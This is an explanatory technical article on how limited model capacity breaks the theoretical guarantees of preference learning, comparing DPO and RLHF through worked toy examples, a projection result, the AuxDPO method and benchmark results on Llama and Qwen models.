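# How limited model capacity weakens guarantees in preference learning and AI alignment

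## What do guarantees in preference learning assume about the model?

Preference learning trains an AI system on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. After many thousands of these judgements, a training procedure adjusts the system to produce more responses like the ones people chose. Language model developers mostly use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness and many of its refusals come from this stage.

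A typical guarantee in preference learning is that, given enough comparisons and an optimiser that finds the minimum of the training loss, the resulting system will behave as well as the preferences allow. Many such theorems also assume, sometimes only in an appendix or a half-sentence, that the system can represent whatever function the mathematics requires. A real system may not be able to, because it has a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the assumption is false, the guarantee can fail, and neither more data nor a better optimiser will restore it.

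### From comparisons to a reward

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. A policy $\pi$, such as a language model, assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The training data consist of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where the annotator preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$.

The usual statistical account of these judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

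$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences.

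A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that gives each prompt and response a single score. Developers often build it from the language model itself by adding one layer that outputs a number, and then choose $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is small when the network scores preferred responses well above rejected ones, and large when it scores them well below. With unlimited data, the minimiser reproduces the true preference probabilities if some setting of $\phi$ can represent them.

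A second stage turns the score into behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, here always the two-stage method), an optimiser searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that were unlikely under the reference. Training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses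 similar to those in its training data, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They derived its loss algebraically from the RLHF objective.

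Start by solving the objective for an arbitrary reward $r$. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that they sum to one. A rearrangement shows that the RLHF objective equals

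$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)\big].$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

**This step requires an unrestricted class of policies.** The maximum is at $\pi^*$ only if the search includes $\pi^*$. The derivation in the DPO paper's appendix optimises over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning every conditional distribution. If the search covers only the policies that a particular network can express, and $\pi^*$ is not one of them, the solution is the expressible policy with the smallest average divergence from $\pi^*$. In general, no closed formula links that policy to the reward, and the remaining steps all use such a formula.

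Taking logarithms inverts it, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is an expression for human preferences in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ alone. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Fitting by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

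$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

It is the reward-model loss again, with $h_\theta$ in the place of $r_\phi$. The quantity $h_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^0$ and $e^1$ gives 0.80 and 0.54, so $Z$ is 1.34 and $\pi^*$ gives A a probability of about 0.60 and B about 0.40. The implicit rewards of $\pi^*$ are $-0.30$ for A and $0.70$ for B. Both are below the true rewards by $\log Z$, about 0.30, which cancels in the difference and leaves the true gap of 1.

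In this example the optimal policy still favours A, the worse response, because the penalty keeps it close to a reference policy that heavily favoured A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats such cases as a separate way for the theory behind DPO to fail. They occur when the reference policy disfavours the better response by a margin that is large relative to the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Limited capacity does not cause this failure, since the example places no restriction on the class of policies.

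Rafailov and colleagues also prove that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then any reward function, up to a shift on each prompt, equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. They conclude that writing rewards in this form does not constrain which rewards DPO can learn. The theorem is correct, but it allows $\pi$ to be any conditional distribution, and the proof does not show that a given transformer can represent the one required. In the paper's experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. This experiment was a good practical argument for DPO in 2023, but it does not show whether the two methods have the same optimum when the network cannot express $\pi^*$.

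### Tabular and parametric classes

A model class is the set of all functions or policies that an architecture can represent. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) distinguish tabular from parametric classes by comparing the policy's number of parameters, $d$, with the number of prompt-response pairs, $m$, assuming finitely many prompts and responses. A tabular class has a free parameter for every pair, so $d = m$, and it can represent any policy. A parametric class has fewer parameters than pairs, so changing the output for one pair can change it for others.

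Language models are far from tabular. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Even a network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters has far fewer parameters than that.

A target reward or policy is realizable if the model class contains it. Otherwise, the class is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues picture the implicit rewards of a $d$-parameter policy as a low-dimensional surface in the $m$-dimensional space of all rewards. Nothing guarantees that the true reward lies on that surface. When it doesn't, DPO projects it onto the surface, and the projection depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

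The guarantees can hold without a tabular class. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026), Shi, Song and colleagues define RLHF and DPO over explicit classes of rewards and policies. They show that with infinite data and exact optimisation, both methods reach the optimum if the true reward lies in the reward class and $\pi^*$ lies in the policy class. Either condition can hold without the other. The reward class may be the less expressive of the two. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known 2022 system that used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. But the policy can also be harder to represent. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on training policies to imitate experts, constructs a family of experts whose value functions (the expected return from each action) all fit in one two-dimensional class, while any policy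 class containing every expert must be exponentially large.

A tabular policy cannot apply what it learns to inputs outside the data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this as a limitation of such policies. If developers trained a tabular policy on a hundred thousand labelled prompts, its behaviour on every other prompt would not change. Preference training is useful only because models share parameters across inputs, but this sharing also produces the failures.

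### Two prompts and one parameter

In the smallest case, a policy faces two prompts, a harmless question and a dangerous request, and can answer or refuse each. It has one parameter $\theta$ and answers each prompt with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. Here $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so it answers half the time. Answering is worth 2 more than refusing on the harmless question and 1 less on the dangerous request.

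| | Harmless question | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap, answer minus refuse | 2 | −1 |
| Best $\theta$ for this prompt alone | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of answering at that $\theta$ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Probability after RLHF on both, equally common | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Suppose the reward model is perfect. When the two prompts are equally common, the RLHF objective depends only on the average gap, 0.5, and its maximum is at $\theta = 0.5$. Training therefore raises the probability of answering the dangerous request from 0.50 to 0.62, although the right value is 0.27. Collecting more comparisons would not change this result, but changing the mix of prompts would. If dangerous requests were three times as common as harmless questions, the average gap would be $-0.25$ and the policy would lean towards refusing both. If each prompt had its own parameter, the optimum would not depend on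 the mix.

DPO gives a third answer, $\theta = 0.30$, because with equal numbers of comparisons from each prompt it matches the average preference probability, about 0.57, instead of the average reward. The derivation above was meant to show that the two methods share an optimum, but they do not when the model has one parameter too few, even with unlimited clean data.

One parameter can be enough to fit two prompts. Suppose the policy answers with probability $\sigma(\theta\,\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is a fixed feature of the prompt, equal to 1 for the harmless question and $-\tfrac12$ for the dangerous request. Then $\theta = 2$ matches the target for both prompts, so the class contains the target even though it still has a single parameter. If answering the dangerous request were worth 2 less instead of 1 less, the class would be misspecified again. Whether a model is big enough therefore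 depends on the form of the model and on the target, not only on the number of parameters.

### Three sources of error

Learning theory has a standard way to separate this kind of failure from others. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained system into three parts. Let $L(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$. Let $f^*$ be the best function of all, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$ the best in the model class $\mathcal F$, $f_n$ the member of the class that best fits $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the one that the optimiser actually returns. Then, on average over training sets,

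$$L(\tilde f_n) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(f^*_{\mathcal F}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(f_n) - L(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde f_n) - L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error is the shortfall of the best member of the class. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, so more data shrinks it. Optimisation error comes from stopping short of the minimum, and longer or better training reduces it. A larger class shrinks approximation error but typically raises estimation error, because it has more ways to fit the sample by accident. In the two-prompt example, all of the shortfall is approximation error.

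Theorists usually study one or two of these terms at a time. Bottou and Bousquet thought the class was unlikely to contain $f^*$, but they held it fixed and left the approximation term out of their asymptotic analysis because it involves choices of model and features that they did not think they could treat in general. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, note that analyses built around a function class often assume exact minimisation and balance the other two terms against each other. A preference-learning theorem that assumes realizability sets the approximation term to zero. This matters in practice because someone relying on such a theorem would naturally try to reduce error by collecting more comparisons, which achieves nothing in the two-prompt example.

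The split also depends on the loss used. Preference learning normally uses the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and a small error in the logistic loss does not guarantee a small error in that number.

### Which comes first, the model or the data?

A common reply to all this is that modern networks are so large that their model class contains, for practical purposes, everything. Whether the reply works depends on the order of two quantifiers:

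- For any finite dataset, some large enough model fits it.
- For any fixed model, some dataset defeats it.

Both statements are true. In the first someone picks the model after seeing the data, and in the second the model comes first.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that for any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any values assigned to them, some two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights fits those values exactly. The construction projects the points onto a line so that they fall in order, then places one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. The first point activates one unit, the second two, and so on, so the resulting system of equations is triangular and always has a solution. A network of modest size relative to a preference dataset can therefore give every response in it whatever score a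 table would have given.

Their experiments showed the same thing on real architectures. The researchers replaced every label in the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard set of images in ten categories, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give, so fitting the sample does not guarantee accuracy on inputs outside it.

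The second statement follows from counting. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) notes that a model's size in bits is its number of parameters times the bits in each. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters therefore has 16 billion bits, and at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ distinct settings. If $n$ preference pairs have no response in common, annotators can choose the winners in $2^n$ ways, each consistent with some reward function. Once $n$ exceeds 16 billion, some of those patterns match no setting of the model. When $n$ is 16 billion plus 20, the model can match fewer than one pattern in a million.

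Measured capacities are lower than this ceiling. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-family models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels and different transformers, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4. The number of bits per parameter depends on the models and the data, but storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If 3.6 bits per parameter carried over to preferences, a billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 billion arbitrary binary judgements.

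People who argue that capacity is not a concern most often cite universal approximation theorems, which fix the target function and the tolerance first and then show that a suitable network exists. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved such a theorem for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For any continuous function $f$ from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there exists a transformer within $\epsilon$ of $f$. Their construction keeps the width of each layer small and fixed, but not the depth. It divides the input space into cubes of side $\delta$ and stores a value for each, which takes on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers for sequences of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers per token. For ten tokens, one number each and $\delta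 = 0.1$, that is around $10^{11}$ layers. They show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the function is only assumed to be continuous. They also measure closeness as an average over the whole domain, so a network within the tolerance may still be badly wrong on a small region, and the theorem therefore does not address safety concerns about rare prompts.

Swapping the quantifiers would give the false claim that one network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function. Treating a deployed language model as tabular would require that claim, because the developer fixes the network before the prompts and preferences it must handle arrive. However, the datasets that a fixed model cannot fit in the counting argument are mostly patternless. Human preferences have a great deal of structure, so the argument does not show that any actual model is too small for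 them.

Some theorems fall between these two, fixing a network size in advance and covering every target in a restricted family. Jiao and colleagues point out that the classical universal approximation results don't give the rate at which error shrinks as the network grows, and they review later results that do. For functions with $s$ bounded derivatives on a $d$-dimensional cube, one such error bound shrinks like $N^{-s/d}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With one derivative and a hundred dimensions, halving that bound takes $2^{100}$ times as many parameters. If the function's Fourier transform satisfies a different condition, the error shrinks like the inverse square root of the number of neurons in any dimension, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. The network size needed therefore depends heavily on which condition the target satisfies. A guarantee of this kind for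 preference learning would have to include an assumption about the shape of human preferences as well as about the network.

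## What does DPO learn when its model cannot represent the best policy?

When the policy class does not contain the best policy, DPO's derivation fails, but training still runs because the DPO loss is defined for any network. In October 2025, Gopalan and colleagues showed that minimising this loss finds the reward, among those the policy class can express, that best reproduces the annotators' preferences, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward is not expressible, two datasets with the same preferences but different proportions of each pair can lead to opposite policies, and one of these may be worse than the model before training.

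### A weighted projection

Take one pair of responses, $y$ and $y'$, to one prompt. Let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers $y$, and $q = \sigma(h_\theta(x,y) - h_\theta(x,y'))$ the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. With unlimited comparisons of this pair, the average DPO loss on it is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + d(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$, the entropy of $p$, measures how divided the annotators are, and training cannot change it. The other term, $d(p\,\|\,q)$, is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $p$ and $q$, which vanishes when $q = p$. Now add up all the pairs, writing $n_{x,y,y'}$ for the number of times annotators compared $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$. The implicit reward that DPO learns is

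$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{h\,\in\,\mathcal{R}^\beta}\; \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_h(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward is in that set, up to a shift on each prompt, every term can be zero at once. The counts then make no difference, and DPO returns the same policy as RLHF. If it is not, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the counts decide which pairs DPO fits well.

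The standard treatment of maximum-likelihood estimation when the true distribution lies outside the model is Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982). *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a simple version of the result. If one member of the model has a smaller KL divergence from the true distribution than any other, then under some regularity conditions the estimate converges to that member, the projection, as the sample grows. DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, so more data brings its estimate closer to the projection rather than to the true reward.

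Fitting a straight line to the curve $y = x^2$ shows why the sampling matters. The best line has slope 1 if the data points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but slope −1 if they are spread evenly from −1 to 0. The slopes differ even when the measurements are perfect. If the curve were a line, either range would give the correct slope.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the same decomposition holds for any Bradley-Terry fit, including the reward models used in RLHF. In DPO, however, the restricted class is the class of policies, so any distortion in the reward also distorts the model's behaviour.

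"Best fit" here means best fit to the preference data, and a policy can fit that data well without being close to the best policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption that preferences follow a logistic curve. It notes that, without a further condition on the objective, a misspecified fit may have several optima far apart, or may favour a reward that matches the preferences but leads to a worse policy.

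### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. There is a single prompt with three possible responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Call them the middle, best and worst response, in that order. The policy has one parameter $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{1}{Z}\,\big[e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1\big], \qquad Z = e^{t} + e^{-t} + 1.$$

Raising $t$ favours the middle response and lowering it favours the best one. The reference policy has $t = 0$, so each response has probability one third and the expected reward is 1.

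With $a = \beta t$, the implicit rewards of the three responses are $a$, $-a$ and 0, up to a shared shift that cancels in comparisons. No value of $a$ fits all three pairs:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap the policy can express | Value of $a$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle minus best | −1 | $2a$ | −0.5 |
| Middle minus worst | 1 | $a$ | 1 |
| Best minus worst | 2 | $-a$ | −2 |

If annotators compare only one pair, DPO picks the value of $a$ in that pair's row. For a mixture, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

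$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2a)-\sigma(-1)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(a)-\sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(a)-\sigma(-2)\big] = 0,$$

where 1, 2 and 3 stand for the middle, best and worst response. The next table contains fresh arithmetic from this equation, not figures copied from the paper. It uses $\beta = 1$, so that $t = a$, and lists mixtures in the order middle–worst, middle–best, best–worst.

| Comparisons in the data | $a$ | P(middle) | P(best) | P(worst) | Expected reward |
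|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Middle–worst only | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 100 : 1 : 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Middle–best only | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Best–worst only | −2.00 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 |

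Gopalan and colleagues ran the 10:1:1 and 1:1:1 mixtures numerically and also got 0.40 and −0.43.

Whenever $a$ is positive, the trained policy makes the middle response more likely than the best one, although annotators prefer the best. Its expected reward is also below 1, so preference training has made the model worse by the annotators' own standard. This happens even though the annotators answer every comparison honestly. They correctly prefer the middle response to the worst one, but the policy can only fit that preference by raising $t$, which lowers the probability of the best response. A second parameter would remove this conflict.

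When the other two pairs are equally common, the sign changes once middle–worst comparisons are about 3.6 times as common as either. The harm is limited in this example, since no value of $t$ brings the expected reward below about 0.845. But it is hard to detect from the training loss. For the 100:1:1 mixture, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, close to 0.58, the lowest value any model could reach.

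Several other explanations for DPO's failures don't apply here. The data are unlimited and the optimiser is exact, so the failure doesn't come from a small sample or poor training. The uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, which satisfies a coverage condition that earlier work had proposed for DPO. The preferences also follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this, which adds up the log-odds of preference around a triangle of responses (first over second, second over third, third over first). The sum is zero on every triangle exactly when some reward function explains the preferences. If it isn't zero, a larger network cannot remove the error. In this example the three terms are −1, 2 and −1, which sum to zero, so a large enough policy class would fit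 the preferences perfectly.

A developer who knew the true reward could choose the counts to get a good result, but wouldn't need preference data. In the conference talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) called this sensitivity to the counts the more disturbing part of the finding, because in general nobody can predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or a bad policy.

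### What RLHF does in the same example

If the reward model is accurate and the optimiser finds the maximum, RLHF cannot produce a policy with lower expected reward than the reference policy it starts from. The reference policy belongs to the policy class and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on the penalised objective must have at least as high an expected reward. This holds whatever other policies the class contains, but an accurate reward model may itself need a capable network.

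In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the exact RLHF optimum is at $t \approx -1.0$, where the best response has probability 0.66 and the expected reward is 1.42. DPO trained only on best–worst comparisons gets a higher expected reward, 1.75, but moves so far from the reference policy that the extra penalty outweighs the extra reward.

For large $\beta$ the optimum has a simple form. A strong penalty keeps $t$ near zero, where the expected reward is roughly $1 - t/3$ and the penalty roughly $\beta t^2/3$. The difference between the two is largest at

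$$t = -\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

Gopalan and colleagues derive the general version. Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the parameters, taken at the reference policy $\theta_0$, and let $F$ be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's output distribution changes as the parameters change. For large $\beta$ the RLHF optimum is approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g,$$

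with a pseudo-inverse if $F$ has no inverse. Reinforcement learning researchers know this as a natural gradient step. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by the change in the parameters, whereas a natural gradient step measures it by the change in the policy's behaviour. In the example $g = -\tfrac13$ and $F = \tfrac23$, which gives $-1/(2\beta)$ again.

The reward enters this formula only through $g$, which has one entry per parameter. A reward function has far more entries, so many different reward functions give the same $g$ and therefore the same policy. Gopalan and colleagues group reward functions that share a $g$ into equivalence classes. In the three-response example, $g$ is the difference between the middle response's reward and the best response's, divided by three. The worst response's reward does not appear because its probability, $1/Z$, peaks at $t = 0$ and barely changes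 for small $t$ of either sign. Rewards of [1, 2, 0] and [1, 2, 5] therefore give the same small step. DPO does depend on the worst response's reward, and it moves in the wrong direction because of comparisons with that response.

Near the reference policy, RLHF can also be described as a projection. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the linearised implicit reward of the RLHF solution is the smallest member of its equivalence class when responses are weighted by their probability under the reference policy. This is a least-squares fit of the true reward with those weights. When reward gaps are small, DPO is also close to a least-squares fit, but weighted by comparison counts. The two methods therefore take almost the same step if the prompts come from the distribution used in RLHF and both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference policy.

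Gopalan and colleagues first assume that response pairs come from the reference policy, but later treat the counts as arbitrary fixed numbers. A uniform reference policy would produce the three pairs equally often, not in the ratio 10:1:1. With equal counts, DPO gives $a = -0.43$, close to the large-$\beta$ RLHF value of −0.5. The remaining difference comes from the curvature of the logistic function, as did the difference between 0.30 and 0.5 in the two-prompt example.

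DPO can lower the expected reward even when each pair is compared equally often. If the same policy starts at $t = 2$, the middle, best and worst responses have probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. A small increase in $t$ then raises the expected reward, mainly by moving probability from the worst response to the middle one. RLHF with large $\beta$ shifts $t$ by about $+0.44/\beta$, but DPO with equal counts shifts it by $-0.43/\beta$, which lowers the expected reward. When pairs are sampled from the reference policy, the middle–worst pair is about 55 times as common as best–worst and 7 times as common as middle–best, and DPO shifts $t$ by $+0.43/\beta$.

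A DPO user with a limited policy class has some reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. Developers who train on a public dataset instead use responses written by other models, and the mix of pairs has no particular relation to what their own model would produce.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use the equivalence classes to repair DPO. The true reward and the linearised implicit reward of the RLHF solution belong to the same class, so their difference is a vector $\delta$ that has no effect on $g$. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response:

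$$h_\theta(x,y) + \delta(x,y), \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

It then minimises the usual logistic loss over $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. The null-space constraint confines $\delta$ to the vectors that a certain matrix of gradients sends to zero, so $\delta$ can only absorb the part of the reward that would not have affected the RLHF step. Without this constraint, $\delta$ could account for all the preferences and the policy would not need to change.

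In the three-response example, the constraint requires the middle and best responses to have the same $\delta$, which we call $c$. The worst response can have $\delta = 0$ because only differences matter. The adjusted rewards for the middle, best and worst responses are then $a + c$, $-a + c$ and 0. Setting $a = -0.5$ and $c = 1.5$ matches the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the solution, provided that the comparisons connect all three responses. In the numerical runs, AuxDPO reached $t = -0.50$ with both the 10:1:1 and the 1:1:1 mixtures, which gives an expected reward of 1.20.

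The DPO figures in those runs match $\beta = 1$. At that setting the exact RLHF optimum is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but covers only half the distance. This is what the theory would lead one to expect, since AuxDPO aims at the large-$\beta$ approximation. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO's solution comes within any chosen tolerance of the RLHF optimum once $\beta$ is large enough, on the assumption that the policy varies smoothly with its parameters. How good the approximation is at other values can be checked in the example:

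| $\beta$ | Large-$\beta$ formula for $t$ | Exact RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −20 |

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for most of their DPO experiments. Whether this is large depends on the reward gaps, which are around 1 or more where annotators mostly agree. There, $\beta$ is many times smaller than the gaps, so AuxDPO lacks a strong theoretical case at commonly used settings. In the three-response example, AuxDPO's direction is still right at $\beta = 0.1$, but no theorem extends this result to other policy classes.

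The diagnosis of DPO does not have the same weakness, because the projection result is exact for every $\beta$. The three-response failure also holds for every $\beta$. Gopalan and colleagues state it for sufficiently large $\beta$, but the gaps this policy can express are exactly $2a$, $a$ and $-a$ at any $\beta$, so a dataset dominated by comparisons between the middle and worst responses reverses the preference and lowers the expected reward.

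### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with about 8 billion, 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, respectively. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP adds a penalty when training lowers the probability of the preferred response.

The researchers used two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, each with ten options. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. In one set of runs, the researchers trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset of about 340,000 comparisons, and evaluated on one of the two benchmarks, so the test questions differed in kind from the training data.

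The percentages of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly were:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the untrained model in five of the ten subjects the paper lists: biology, economics, health, history and law. AuxDPO did better than the untrained model in all ten.

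Another measure was accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, after training on UltraFeedback, DPO improved accuracy by 14% relative to the untrained model for both Llama models but reduced it by 8% for Qwen. AuxDPO improved it by 32% for the larger Llama, 43% for the smaller one and 18% for Qwen. AuxDPO came first in every comparison except the smaller Llama on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training, where IPO was slightly ahead.

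On most of the eight processors used for the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO occupied about 82 GiB of memory, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### Was misspecification the cause?

AuxDPO's gains over DPO are large, but they may not come from correcting for limited capacity. The best evidence that they do is an experiment in which Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters. They trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a model's layers, only the last layer, or only a small adapter attached to it. Over 20 random seeds, accuracy generally rose with the trainable fraction and levelled off beyond 75%. They report that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings, as we would expect if DPO suffers from a small policy class. Comparing the three models gives less support for this explanation. On RewardBench 2, with training and test data from the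 same source, AuxDPO led DPO by 9 to 11 percentage points for all three, although the largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

After UltraFeedback training, IPO and DPOP both beat DPO on MMLU-Pro by about 5 points, even though neither adds variables to escape misspecification. So at least part of DPO's shortfall there can be fixed without using the null space. The part that AuxDPO's theory might explain is its lead of nearly 7 points over DPOP.

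The tests also measured correct answers to exam questions, whereas the projection argument concerns the reward behind the training preferences. The natural test would be whether the trained model earns more of that reward. The untrained model scored about 10% in chemistry and engineering, the same as guessing among ten options, and AuxDPO raised those scores to 27% and 32%. General preference data are unlikely to have taught it that much engineering, so some of the improvement may come from giving a usable answer more often.

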